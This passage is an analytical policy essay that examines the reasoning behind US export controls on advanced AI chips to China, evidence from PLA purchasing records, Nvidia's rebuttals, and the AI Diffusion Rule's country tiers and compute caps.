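The density test was meant to stop buyers from replacing one large chip with several small ones. Suppose a designer splits a chip with a TPP of 4,800 and an area of 600 square millimetres into three chips, each with a TPP of 1,600 and an area of 200 square millimetres. Each smaller chip still needs a licence because its density is 8. If the designer instead makes four chips with a TPP of 1,200 each, none reaches 1,600, so the chip control does not apply. The test therefore only partly solves the problem of clusters, which had made the MTOPS limits ineffective, though the separate supercomputer control could still cover a large enough system.

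BIS explained that chips below the old limits had still been useful for training advanced AI with military applications. It did not name a military task that needs a chip scoring 1,600 or 4,800. The 2022 line of 4,800 fell just below the 4,992 scored by Nvidia's A100, the company's leading AI chip of 2020. That line seems to be based on the market, whereas Goodman and colleagues had at least tied their upper bound to military needs.

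### The harms BIS named

In the 2022 rule the Bureau of Industry and Security stated that China was already using advanced computing for several purposes that concerned the United States:

- designing and testing weapons, including nuclear weapons, hypersonic missiles and other advanced missiles, and analysing their effects on the battlefield
- making military decisions, planning and logistics faster and more accurate
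- running autonomous military systems, such as those for electronic warfare, radar, signals intelligence and jamming
- monitoring and tracking its own citizens

The last of these is a human rights concern, and a government could object to it even if it did not affect the military balance. In 2023 BIS put more weight on the most capable AI models and added cyber attacks, unmanned combat systems, automatic target recognition and guidance for hypersonic weapons to the list.

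BIS did not estimate the size of any of these harms, such as how much sooner a missile would be ready or how many more targets an army could find. In the 2022 rule, it did estimate the added paperwork. BIS expected 1,700 more licence applications a year, which at 29.4 minutes per standard form comes to about 830 hours.

Two passages come closer to estimating the risk. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cited a 2021 forecast by the US intelligence agencies that China would at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade. The forecast indicates the scale of the threat but not how much chips contribute to it, and China could presumably build many more warheads of existing designs without better computers. The 2023 rule contains the nearest thing to a probability. When a commenter questioned the restrictions on Americans who help Chinese chip factories, BIS replied that there was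 a "significant possibility" that such work could involve weapons of mass destruction, though it accepted that in some cases the work might not.

A secret assessment may exist. BIS wrote that the 2022 rule followed "extensive" government consideration of how chips and supercomputers enable military modernisation, and that the 2023 revision drew on information from the intelligence agencies. According to BIS officials cited in GAO's *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls* (December 2024), BIS began preparing the rules in spring 2022, using information that the National Security Council had sent in January and public comments from 2018. It consulted Energy Department experts on the technology, an advisory committee with industry members on how to limit market disruption, and experts in government and companies on technical specifications. GAO was not looking for a threat assessment, and its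 account does not mention one.

### The case for covering every buyer

BIS never set out its argument for a countrywide control in one place. Put together from the two rules, it has three premises:

1. Advanced chips are useful to China's armed forces.
2. Neither exporters nor the US government can reliably tell which Chinese buyers will put the chips to military use.
3. If officials cannot rule out military use by a buyer, they should presume that the sale is too risky.

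It follows that officials should presume refusal for every buyer in China.

There is good evidence for the first premise, that advanced computing is militarily useful, but most of what BIS cited concerns older kinds of computing. The National University of Defense Technology built supercomputers with American parts. BIS also linked computing facilities at several listed organisations to the design of stealth technology, hypersonic missiles and nuclear weapons. This is largely simulation work, for which TPP is a poor measure. The supercomputer control fits this evidence much better than the chip control. BIS asserted that China was already using advanced computing for the AI applications on its list, such as planning and electronic warfare, but described no particular system or unit.

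One commenter objected that China's military systems mostly run on older chips made in China. BIS conceded that some weapons may not need the newest chips, but answered that advanced chips were "critical" for hypersonic missiles and for supercomputers used to design weapons. Part of the disagreement is over whether to count the chips used to design a weapon as well as those inside it. A missile that carries an old chip can be designed using new ones in a data centre, so a survey of the electronics inside weapons would miss much of the benefit. But BIS offered no evidence of its own on how much advanced chips contribute, and the law requires them to make a significant contribution to military potential, not just to be useful.

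The first premise also does not justify a countrywide rule by itself. The 2022 rule included a narrower measure that extended the licence requirement for 28 organisations already on the Entity List to many more foreign-made goods. BIS could have used only this measure if those organisations had been its only concern.

BIS went further because of military-civil fusion, China's strategy of removing the barriers that separate its civilian research and companies from its armed forces and defence industry. BIS argued that this strategy makes it harder to know which goods are for military use. Its older controls generally applied only when an American knew that a transaction would contribute to a prohibited use, so they lost much of their effect if nobody could know. BIS also cited past cases in which chips designed by Chinese companies had ended up supporting the military.

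One objection is that the government had made little effort to tell buyers apart. The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counted 62 checks that BIS approved on goods after delivery to China and Hong Kong in fiscal year 2022, out of about two million exports of all kinds. The number rose to 238 the next year, so more checks were evidently possible. According to GAO, the part of BIS that reviews licences had 217 funded positions in fiscal year 2013 and 218 in 2024, despite the new controls on China and Russia. Some of the difficulty in telling buyers apart may therefore come from a lack of staff.

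More inspectors would help only partly, because a buyer can still hide what a computer is running, as in the 1990s. A buyer who applies honestly can also change plans later. An internet company that wants chips for its shopping site this year may accept a navy contract next year.

BIS's own notification procedure of 2023 let exporters send weaker chips to China, but not to military users or for military uses. That restriction makes sense only if exporters can often recognise a military buyer. BIS could reasonably answer that a mistake with a weaker chip does less damage, but the argument depends on how much damage a mistake would do, and BIS did not publish an estimate of this.

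Officials who do not know what share of a company's chips will reach the military need a further reason to refuse sales by default, since the share may be small. The best reason is probably that a sale is hard to undo. Chips keep working for years and the seller cannot recall them, whereas officials can lift a ban the next month if it turns out to be unnecessary.

Lifting a ban may not undo its effects either. When a commenter wrote that the 2022 rule had given China's own suppliers a significant boost, BIS accepted that the restrictions might give Chinese companies a chance to fill gaps in the market. BIS had considered foreign availability when it wrote the rule, and had aimed the controls at items that China needed but did not make itself. A year later, it was still asking the public for information on what Chinese companies could produce, as evidence of how long that gap would last.

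BIS did not apply the 2022 licence requirement to "deemed exports", in which a company shares controlled technology or software with a foreign national inside the United States. The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General warned in its *Management Alert* (2023) that this could pose a significant risk of unauthorised releases to China's military.

### How the second premise changes the aim

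Military-civil fusion can undermine export licensing in several ways, with different implications for policy. A defence institute may buy chips through a front company, which better investigation could expose. A genuine company may resell its chips to the army or run jobs for it. That would be harder to detect, but the harm still depends on an identifiable military use. A company may also develop a method or model for civilian customers and then pass it to the army, which benefits from the company's chips without having used them.

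If that last route is the main worry, the buyer's honesty makes no difference. Every chip that improves Chinese AI is a potential military asset, and the only way to limit the military benefit is to limit the progress of the whole sector. An official whose aim is to prevent military use then has to refuse the same sales as one whose aim is to keep a technology lead, and the two could write the same rule.

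The case against a front company rests on facts about that company, while the case against a whole sector depends on how well Chinese institutions turn civilian AI into military strength. China's official strategy shows that its leaders want this, but bureaucracies often fail to deliver what governments want. In its stated reasons, BIS treats the strategy as if it were already working well.

BIS's stated aim in the 2022 rule was to limit China's ability to obtain advanced chips or "further develop AI" for uses contrary to American interests, but the rule's licence requirement covers all uses. A Chinese hospital that wanted the chips to read X-rays would face the same presumption of denial as a missile designer's civilian supplier, although it could try to persuade officials to make an exception.

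### "As large of a lead as possible"

Three weeks before the rule, President Biden's national security adviser gave a broader reason for export controls. Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, told a technology conference that the United States had previously followed a "sliding scale", trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead in key technologies. He said this was no longer enough, and that for technologies as fundamental as advanced logic and memory chips, "we must maintain as large of a lead ..."

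Under a sliding scale, officials can lift controls on older products as the best ones improve, much as Washington kept raising its MTOPS limits. A policy of seeking the largest possible lead includes no point for lifting controls, and it gives officials no reason to stop tightening them until the drawbacks become too great. Sullivan did not say when that would be or estimate what an extra year of lead would be worth.

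Sullivan also had military effects in mind. He said that advances in computing were driving military modernisation, and he pointed to the sanctions on Russia, which had reportedly forced it to use dishwasher chips in military equipment. Such controls, he said, could "over time degrade" an adversary's battlefield capabilities. The two aims support each other in the speech, and he did not say which should take priority if they conflicted.

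A commenter later quoted the speech to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) as evidence of a major change in policy. In its 2023 reply, BIS called the speech an example of the administration previewing its policy and said the October 2022 controls were consistent with it. The aim of keeping a technology lead was therefore part of the official account of the rule. BIS then returned to the military argument, writing that the controls resulted from the speed of advances that could serve "the most sensitive national security activities".

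Officials nevertheless insisted that the controls were narrow. BIS described them as "focused" and contrasted them with broad controls "such as on an entire country". It denied that they were protectionist and wrote that it had not intended to affect China's production of older types of chip. It also confirmed that the chip controls did not cover routers or other telecoms equipment. Sullivan later described the approach as "a small yard and high fence". That description fits the products, since most goods, and most chips, were not controlled, but the chip rule applied to every buyer in China. In 2023 BIS extended the rule to many other countries and to the foreign branches of Chinese companies.

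Gregory Allen, an analyst at CSIS, put more weight on the breadth of the controls than on the short product list. In CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, he identifies three aims behind the 2022 and 2023 rules: to "choke off China's access to the future of AI" and high-performance computing, to stop China from buying or making substitutes, and to protect American companies' revenue by letting them keep selling less advanced products. The first aim is not limited to military AI, and it explains the countrywide scope more simply than BIS's argument about indistinguishable buyers. An expert comment republished in Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) also describes American policy as an attempt to slow Chinese AI and give the United States time to advance its own.

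Chinese critics went further and saw the controls as an effort to hold back the country's development. In an opinion piece for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, Lamb (2022) attributed American strategy to a "Cold War mentality" and cited Sullivan's speech on technological leadership. China's government filed a complaint with the World Trade Organization in December 2022 and accused Washington of stretching the concept of national security to restrict ordinary trade.

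The product list is evidence against the strongest version of this charge, that the controls were meant to cripple China's economy, because they left alone the older chips used in cars and appliances. But AI is useful across an economy, so holding back a country's AI sector will also do some harm to its hospitals, factories and shops, even if no one intended it. BIS did not estimate that harm, which would matter for judging how China might retaliate, a possibility commenters had raised.

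### What official reviews have examined

In January 2024, Senators Romney and Hassan asked GAO to assess the effectiveness of the controls, as a congressional commission on China had recommended (Romney and Hassan 2024). The report GAO delivered that December covers how BIS developed the rules, how companies complied and what they found difficult. GAO analysed 145 public comments and interviewed companies, their lawyers and trade associations. GAO wrote that it "did not assess effectiveness of the rules in achieving their objectives".

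The Commerce Department's inspector general has looked at military-civil fusion more directly, but also through BIS's procedures. Its 2024 report, *BIS' Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats*, was mostly favourable about licensing. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says*, the auditors judged the process adequate for reducing the risk that officials would wrongly approve goods that could help China's military, but found that BIS had not minimised the risk of unauthorised releases of technology and software. The audit assessed the licensing process, which could be adequate even if it relied on a poor estimate of what a chip would do for the Chinese army.

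The 2026 audit by the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General was much harsher, and concluded that BIS had not taken adequate action to enforce its controls on China and Hong Kong. Between fiscal years 2020 and 2024, BIS approved 642 checks on delivered goods, about one for every 14,600 exports. Its records still listed 99 of these checks as open. Of those 99, 23 had never taken place, involving goods worth $1.75 million. Half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year.

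Because of these lapses, BIS staff failed to put 13 Chinese parties with unsatisfactory results on an internal watch list that would have brought closer scrutiny of their later purchases. Managers learned of the backlog only from the auditors. BIS accepted the recommendations and added the 13 parties to the list or opened leads for investigation.

The figures cover all controlled exports, so they do not show how many AI chips were diverted. BIS made so few checks that it would have missed most violations, so the small number it found is weak evidence that the controls kept chips from the military. Neither GAO nor the inspector general studied the Chinese military institutes whose work the controls were meant to hinder.

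## What Chinese military purchasing records show

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), buy some of their equipment through public notices. A unit that wants a server or software posts a tender (an open invitation to bid) and often a later notice naming the winner. The PLA publishes these notices to attract commercial companies that have not worked with it before, according to *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026). The notices are the best public evidence of Chinese military demand for American chips, though they omit secret purchases.

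### What WireScreen counted

The fullest public count of chip requests comes from WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses. WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) covers more than 3,800 Chinese military and government purchasing records from 2019 to 2025, all of which concern high-end chips and computing, according to The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026). More than 540 of the records, about one in seven, name a specific accelerator, a chip built for AI and other heavy calculation. The share of all Chinese military purchases that do so must be far smaller. WireScreen's public summary does not explain how the company chose the records.

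WireScreen counted records, and a single record can cover two chips or several thousand. Nvidia's A100 appears in 177 records and the H100 in 58. The A800 appears in 70 and the H800 in 17; Nvidia made both for China to comply with the 2022 limits. Those four chips account for at most 322 of the 540 records. The rest list other models, some of which may never have been under export control.

The A100 came out two years before the countrywide ban, and WireScreen's total does not separate requests made before the ban from those made after it. The H100 records are better evidence of demand under the controls, because that chip was new when the ban began and most requests for it probably came afterwards.

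The buyers include nearly every branch of the PLA, with units that simulate nuclear explosions, carry out cyber attacks and plan war games. The largest buyer among the branches was the Cyberspace Force, which handles cyberwarfare, reconnaissance and domestic surveillance. In January 2024 one of its units in Beijing sought four servers with A100 chips and required that they run hashcat, a password-cracking program. Another cyber unit bought A100s and A800s together with American network-security equipment. WireScreen thinks the unit was probably building a range for practising attacks.

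A tender shows that a unit wanted a chip, and an award shows that a supplier agreed to provide it, but neither proves delivery. The title of WireScreen's announcement goes further than the records when it states that the PLA "has been acquiring" the chips. So did the study's author, John Costello, when he told The New York Times that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military.

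The Wire China reports that in 2022 Sitonholy, then a high-ranking Nvidia sales partner, won a contract worth about $117,000 to supply accelerators to a Cyberspace Force unit in Guangdong. As is usually the case, the records show the award but not whether the company delivered the goods. In 2024 the US Commerce Department sanctioned Sitonholy for acquiring American goods to support the PLA's modernisation. American officials evidently believed that some goods had reached the PLA, though not necessarily these accelerators.

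After the controls of 2022 and 2023, the Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, a main research institute of the Cyberspace Force, could not complete some of its tenders for American AI technology and had to repost them in another form. A count of records overstates the number of purchases because it includes failed and repeated tenders. It also understates demand because secret purchases are missing from the records. Nobody has published an estimate of either error.

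### What the PLA wants AI to do

Probasco and her co-authors at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied the purposes of military AI more than the hardware. They used keywords and a language model to pick out more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, then read a large subset themselves. Their broad definition of AI-related requests included those for self-driving vehicles, specialised chips and data labelling. They did not count requests by task, because many were vague or covered several tasks at once.

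Many of the requests concern detection and tracking. PLA units wanted software that combines satellite images, radar and video to identify and track ships, vehicles and aircraft. Several wanted help recognising submarines by sound, and others wanted forecasts of the underwater temperatures that affect sonar. Probasco and colleagues interpret these requests as an effort to counter American strengths at sea and in space.

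The PLA also wanted systems to advise commanders, partly because it sees weaknesses in its own officers. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others covered jamming, defending networks against intruders and producing fake video from a library of material in at least ten languages.

Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system. The researchers concluded that the PLA was running many cheap experiments. They could not tell which requests led to working systems, or how well any of them performed.

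The study largely left requests for semiconductors to later research. It is good evidence that the PLA wants AI for hunting submarines, and WireScreen's study is good evidence that the PLA wants Nvidia chips. But few public records connect a particular chip to a particular capability.

In April 2026, two of the same researchers, McFaul and Bresnick, supplied some of those connections in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. They describe a PLA laboratory that asked for sixteen H100s in May 2025. The laboratory wanted to use Chinese language models in research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling, which probably concerns how objects appear to radar and heat sensors. Another unit wanted a server with Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for China, to run simulations. The researchers found hundreds of requests for American AI hardware but wrote that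 they could not assess the scale of its use from their documents.

Purchasing records also show the PLA asking for AI models that Chinese companies had trained on American chips. One unit wanted a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to help control a group of unmanned vehicles, and another wanted a cyber training ground that could connect to DeepSeek for "intelligent attack".

Blocking military orders for chips would not stop the PLA from benefiting in this way, so McFaul and Bresnick argue on military grounds for limiting compute to slow China's leading AI companies. The effect of these limits would depend on how much worse the PLA's next-best model would be. The loss might be small for routine jobs such as translation, because the PLA can also download models that companies elsewhere release openly.

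### Patents and research papers

Patents and research papers can show that a military institute actually used a chip, because their authors describe the equipment they used. In October 2025 Reuters published a review of hundreds of papers, patents and purchasing records, which the Taipei Times reprinted. The reporters found 35 patent applications from the previous two years that referred to using A100s. They came from academics at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and at the "Seven Sons", a group of Chinese universities with a history of defence research. The same institutions filed 15 AI patents citing Ascend chips from China's Huawei.

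As recently as June 2025, the engineering university of the Rocket Force, the branch that operates China's land-based missiles, applied to patent a system for detecting targets in remote-sensing images. The university stated in its application that it had trained the model on A100s.

Reuters could not determine whether the institutes had bought their A100s before the ban or whether all the products had been built. A patent may also describe something that is not in military service. The ratio of 35 to 15 is a poor guide to current demand because laboratories keep using old machines and a patent does not show how many chips its inventors had.

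Similar evidence exists for nuclear weapons work. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nuclear Lab Uses Intel, Nvidia Chips Despite Ban*, the Wall Street Journal reviewed research papers from the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which has been blacklisted since 1997, and found that the academy used Intel processors and Nvidia graphics cards that anyone could buy on the open market.

### Nvidia's position

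Nvidia denies that China's military depends on its chips. Jensen Huang, its co-founder and longtime chief executive, has said that the military "simply can't rely" on American chips because of security concerns. A company spokesman, John Rizzo, compared such reliance to the American military using Chinese technology.

Chinese policy favors domestic technology, and many PLA requests require it. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, an American policy group, told Reuters that the military was making more use of contractors who claim to use only Chinese hardware. But PLA units have kept naming Nvidia products in their tenders, so security concerns about foreign hardware have evidently not deterred all of them.

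Rizzo also said that China has "more than enough domestic chips for all of its military applications". This is plausible judging by quantity alone. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026) cites reports that Huawei will make only 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, equal to less than 1% of the computing capacity that its American competitors produce. That is very little for a national AI industry, but far more than all the quantities in the military records. If Beijing gave the PLA priority for Huawei's chips, Chinese companies would bear the shortage.

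Software is probably part of the reason Chinese military units look for Nvidia chips. *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that a commission that advises Congress on China listed Nvidia's CUDA programming system among the areas where China still trails. A laboratory with years of programs written for CUDA would have to adapt them to a Huawei chip and might get slower results. Losing access to Nvidia would delay the laboratory's work and add to it, but the laboratory may still be able to do the job.

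Nvidia also argues that the quantities are trivial. Rizzo said that advanced AI systems typically run on 100,000 chips or more, far more than are in WireScreen's records. The company told The Wire China that it was "silly" to suggest that the PLA relies on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs". (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the type of chip Nvidia makes.) Rizzo had told Reuters in 2025 that small quantities of old products enable nothing new, and that military use without Nvidia's support and software would be a "nonstarter".

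A company needs a network of 100,000 chips to train one of the most capable general models, but many military jobs are much smaller, as the cyber unit's request for four servers suggests. The claim about support is also hard to reconcile with the Rocket Force university's patent, unless research depends less on Nvidia's help than a system in service does.

Costello replied by asking Nvidia how many of its advanced chips it would consider acceptable for the PLA to have. The question is fair, but nobody can answer it without knowing what the chips would do. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of repeatedly lying to justify sales to China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). She said she had never met an American who thought China's military should be allowed to use American AI against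 the United States. Nvidia does not defend such use, so the dispute is over whether its sales contribute to it.

Huang once insisted that China was not using American chips to train its weapons, but two days before the Senate hearing he answered House members' questions for nearly 12 hours, largely with "I do not recall" or "I don't know", according to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips*. His reduced certainty weakens Nvidia's assurances, but it is not evidence that the PLA uses the chips.

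### Military and commercial quantities

The visible military orders are much smaller than commercial ones. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), by C4ADS, a Washington research group that investigates illicit trade, counted at least 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes procured in six and a half months. Many of these buyers had military ties, but some of the stated purposes were civilian, such as a hospital's AI system. *China Firms Order $35 Billion in Nvidia Chips, Reuters Says* (2026) reports commercial orders from three large Chinese internet companies, and Stan gives Nvidia's licensed sales of its Hopper family, which includes the H100 and H200.

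| Buyer | Quantity or value | What the source establishes |
|---|---|---|
| PLA cyber unit, January 2024 | 4 servers with A100s | Request |
| PLA laboratory, May 2025 | 16 H100s | Request |
| Universities and institutes, July 2025 to January 2026 | At least 56 restricted chips, $1.7 million | Contracts |
| National University of Defense Technology | Cluster of 474 servers, about $55 million | Award |
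| Licensed buyers in China, third quarter of 2026 | Hopper chips, $2.4 billion | Sales |
| Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance, 2026 | More than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards, over $35 billion | Orders |

The 3 million cards are weaker than an H100 and cost less than $12,000 each, so it is better to compare purchases by value than by number. The $55 million cluster, the largest contract WireScreen documented, equals just over 2% of one quarter's licensed Hopper sales and less than 0.2% of the three companies' order. Nvidia told customers that it could not guarantee it would fill the orders.

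The contract for that cluster is also the hardest to reconcile with Nvidia's "few dozen". If each server held eight accelerators, a common arrangement, the cluster would contain about 3,800. But the price, about 835,000 yuan a server, suggests fewer or cheaper chips. Northwestern Polytechnical University, one of the Seven Sons, paid 874,700 yuan for two H200s in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026), a Reuters report.

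### Why small orders are hard to block

The university has been on the American blacklist since 2001, yet it bought the two chips for its management school from a little-known supplier inside China. Border officials cannot stop a sale within China, and the supplier can draw on a large stock of chips already there. AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026) cites a Reuters finding of more than $3 billion in Chinese computing projects that use restricted Nvidia chips. *Nvidia Faces China AI Crisis as $3 Billion Pipeline Draws US Scrutiny* (2026) notes that this total mixes plans, signed contracts and completed installations.

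Small orders are also easy to overlook. In late 2022 a signals-intelligence unit in Nanjing awarded a $354,000 construction contract that included four Nvidia workstations. WireScreen traced 374 companies behind the purchases it studied, some with a single employee, so blacklisting one supplier leaves hundreds of others. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* found that at least 23 of the more than 120 Chinese partners Nvidia lists had won bids since 2022 to supply blacklisted or military-linked buyers. The average contract was worth about $250,000, and the records do not show that every deal included Nvidia products.

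If the three internet companies received all 3 million cards, a control that kept 99.9% of them from the military would still let 3,000 through, more than fifty times the number that C4ADS counted. An earlier CSET study, *Silicon Twist*, concluded that both restrictions on military suppliers and a nationwide embargo had potentially serious limitations and could harm American interests.

A military project that needed 100,000 American chips, however, would have to buy them through hundreds of small suppliers or take them from a company that would notice the loss. Nvidia's figure therefore supports part of the case for controls. They can probably keep the PLA from training the largest models on American hardware it owns, even if they cannot stop a unit from buying four servers.

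### What would show a gain in military strength

Even proof that the chips had arrived would not show what the PLA gained from them. Most of the records The Wire China reviewed do not state how the buyer would use the equipment, and even a stated use can be ambiguous. In April 2026 an institute at Northwestern Polytechnical rented computing services with at least 24 A100s to simulate structures and fluid flow. Such simulations could be for work on a missile, a civilian aircraft or a student's thesis.

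When a record makes the intended use clear, the military's gain from an advanced chip depends on what it could use instead. Password cracking divides easily among processors, like the code-breaking that suited clusters in the 1990s, so a cyber unit that cannot get A100s can use a larger number of weaker chips, though this takes more money and electricity. The export control would have made password cracking more expensive without preventing it.

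Fielded systems would be stronger evidence than purchasing records. Analysts might be able to trace the software in a captured drone or a missile sold abroad to a model trained on American chips. Test results would help measure the benefit of those chips, for example by showing how many submarines a model detected and how much worse it did when its designers had only domestic hardware. Intelligence on a programme's internal schedule could show how long it waited for compute and whether a lack of compute was holding it back.

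Public sources offer only partial evidence of what DeepSeek's models add to Chinese military systems. In February 2025 the state arms maker Norinco unveiled a DeepSeek-powered military vehicle that could drive itself on support missions at 50 kilometres per hour, but outsiders do not know how it would have performed with another model. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours to do the same. Reuters could not verify the claim, and speed alone does not show that the assessments were good.

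The evidence that controls have harmed the PLA is slightly better. Senior Colonel Zhu Qichao, who leads a research centre at the National University of Defense Technology, told Reuters in 2024 that American restrictions had affected its AI research "to some degree". Costello found that military buyers lowered some of their technical requirements and took about a year to adapt to the controls. That year is the closest thing to a measured delay in the public record, but it applies to purchasing, and no one has shown that it delayed any weapon.

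Bresnick reports that the Trump administration's nominee to lead the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, told Congress that the PLA was "aggressively" seeking American chips. The State Department told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations. The Pentagon declined to comment when Reuters asked about the PLA's use of AI.

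According to FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, the Pentagon's December 2025 report on China went further and stated that the Chinese military remains reliant on American AI chips. This contradicts Nvidia, and the Pentagon has access to intelligence that WireScreen and CSET lack. But "reliant" could mean that a few laboratories prefer CUDA or that major weapons programmes would stall without Nvidia, and the right policy depends on which is true.

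The congressional commission on China, which is not an intelligence agency, repeated in November 2026 that the PLA was seeking Nvidia's best chips. It also found a substantial gap in compute between the United States and China and attributed it largely to export controls. Because that gap is between the two countries as a whole, it is evidence about the technology lead but does not show how much compute the PLA has or needs.

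## Judging third countries: the AI Diffusion Rule and the Gulf chip deals

A Chinese company that cannot buy American chips directly may get them through a company in a third country. When officials review a sale to Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates (UAE), they therefore need to estimate how likely the chips are to be moved to China, whether Chinese companies could use them while they stay in the buyer's country, and whether the buyer would turn to a Chinese supplier if refused. They are usually less concerned about the buying country's own military.

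The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, a week before the Biden administration left office in January 2025. The rule required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, then exempted some buyers and limited how many chips others could buy, depending on where they were based.

### Three groups of countries

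| Group | Countries | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 18 partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | No licence for local companies that certify compliance |
| Middle | Most of the world, including India, Poland, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the UAE | Approval presumed up to a national cap, then refusal |
| Bottom | Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran | Existing restrictions unchanged |

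The scheme resembled the 1996 country tiers, but its main limit applied to the total computing power a country received rather than the speed of a single machine, so networking many chips together would not get around it.

Countries in the AI Diffusion Rule's top group had to meet two tests. Their governments needed measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technology, and their companies had to be likely to use AI in ways that served the common security and foreign-policy interests of the United States and its allies. Later in the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security describes the second test as a test of economic benefit. The bureau published no findings about individual countries, so outsiders could not tell which test Poland or Singapore had failed.

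Public evidence on smuggling only partly matches the list. Grunewald and Fist (2025) collected press reports on smuggling routes in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a working paper for the Washington think tank CNAS. According to these reports, traders had moved Nvidia hardware to Hong Kong through Malaysia and Indonesia, both in the middle group, but also through Japan, in the top group. Taiwan was in the top group too, although its chipmaker TSMC had reportedly made two to three million processor dies for China's Huawei and was under American investigation. A few cases are weak evidence of a country's overall risk. To rank countries by risk, BIS would have needed the share of each country's chips that were diverted, and it published no such figure.

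### The harms and the control on model weights

In a February 2024 assessment cited by BIS, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, found that AI models could support military and intelligence work, help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, strengthen cyber attacks and assist mass surveillance. In this argument, the middle-group countries are mostly places from which chips or models might leak, and BIS accepted some risk of leakage even in allied countries with strong export controls.

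The rule also covered model weights, the numbers set in training that determine a model's output. Anyone who copies the weights has the model and can more easily remove its safeguards. BIS required a licence to export the weights of any unpublished model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and would by default refuse licences for countries outside the top group. BIS wrote that a terrorist organisation that obtained such weights could gain permanent access to everything the model can do.

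According to BIS, technical experts across the government agreed that models of this size would "significantly reduce the barriers" to dangerous activities. BIS published no test results to support this, and no estimate of how much easier it would become to make a weapon or carry out an attack.

BIS treated foreign availability more carefully. It exempted published weights and those of any unpublished model weaker than the best published one, since nobody would have reason to steal a weaker model. The control would have narrowed automatically as published models improved. The computer limits of the 1990s had no such mechanism, so officials had to argue over each increase.

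BIS justified the rule under both the military-potential test and the leadership paragraph of the 2018 Act. It also expected a staged release to allow time to understand each generation of models and develop safeguards before the strongest ones spread. This comes close to the aim of slowing AI development, but the rule would have slowed only the spread of advanced AI, because American laboratories could have kept building larger models.

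### Where the caps came from

From 2025 to 2027, each middle-group country could receive chips with a combined TPP of 790 million. Dividing by the H100's TPP gives the number of chips:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900

The national cap was about 50,000 H100s, and a government could get it doubled by giving Washington satisfactory security assurances. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025) points out that chips delivered before 2025 did not count toward the cap. Sales under the small-order exemption, which allowed each buyer about 1,700 H100s a year, did not count either, so thirty buyers could together receive as many chips in a year as the national cap allowed.

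BIS did not explain how it arrived at 790 million. The same cap applied to every country in the group, including both Iceland and India, which has more than 1.4 billion people. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* commented specifically on this uniformity.

A company in the middle group could get far more chips if it passed a security review and became a "validated end user". Its quota in each country was scheduled to rise from 633 million TPP in early 2025 to 5.064 billion in 2027, or from about 40,000 H100s to 320,000. BIS seems to have chosen round numbers of chips and converted them to TPP, since every quota in the schedule is an exact multiple of 15,825, which is almost the H100's score.

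BIS did give a reason for these quotas, which was to keep each company's cluster about 12 months behind the size needed to train the most advanced models. The quota for the end of 2026 equals 270,000 H100s, so BIS apparently expected the leading clusters to reach about that size by the end of 2025. BIS referred to an "extensive analysis" of cluster sizes but did not publish it.

A year's delay measures technological lead. It would apply to a Brazilian company with perfect security as much as to one that leaked chips. BIS could argue that a leak does less damage if the chips or models are a year behind, but that argument depends on year-old models being much less dangerous, which BIS did not show.

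The national cap alone also would not have prevented the danger BIS had described. If an H100 achieves 40% of its peak speed in training, as Grunewald and Fist assume, a country that put its whole allowance of 50,000 into one cluster could train a model with 10²⁶ operations, the size BIS considered dangerous, in about 58 days. BIS did restrict such training by validated companies.

The rule also barred a US company with the broadest form of validated status from placing more than 7% of its AI computing power in any one middle-group country, or more than half outside the United States. The 7% limit reduced how much could be lost in any one country. The 50% limit makes more sense as a way to keep the industry in the United States than as a guard against diversion, because it treated a data centre in Britain or Japan the same as one in the UAE.

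BIS estimated the paperwork the AI Diffusion Rule would create, as it had in 2022, and expected 800 more submissions. It gave no figure for lost sales or for how many chips the rule would keep from being diverted.

### Arguments over the rule

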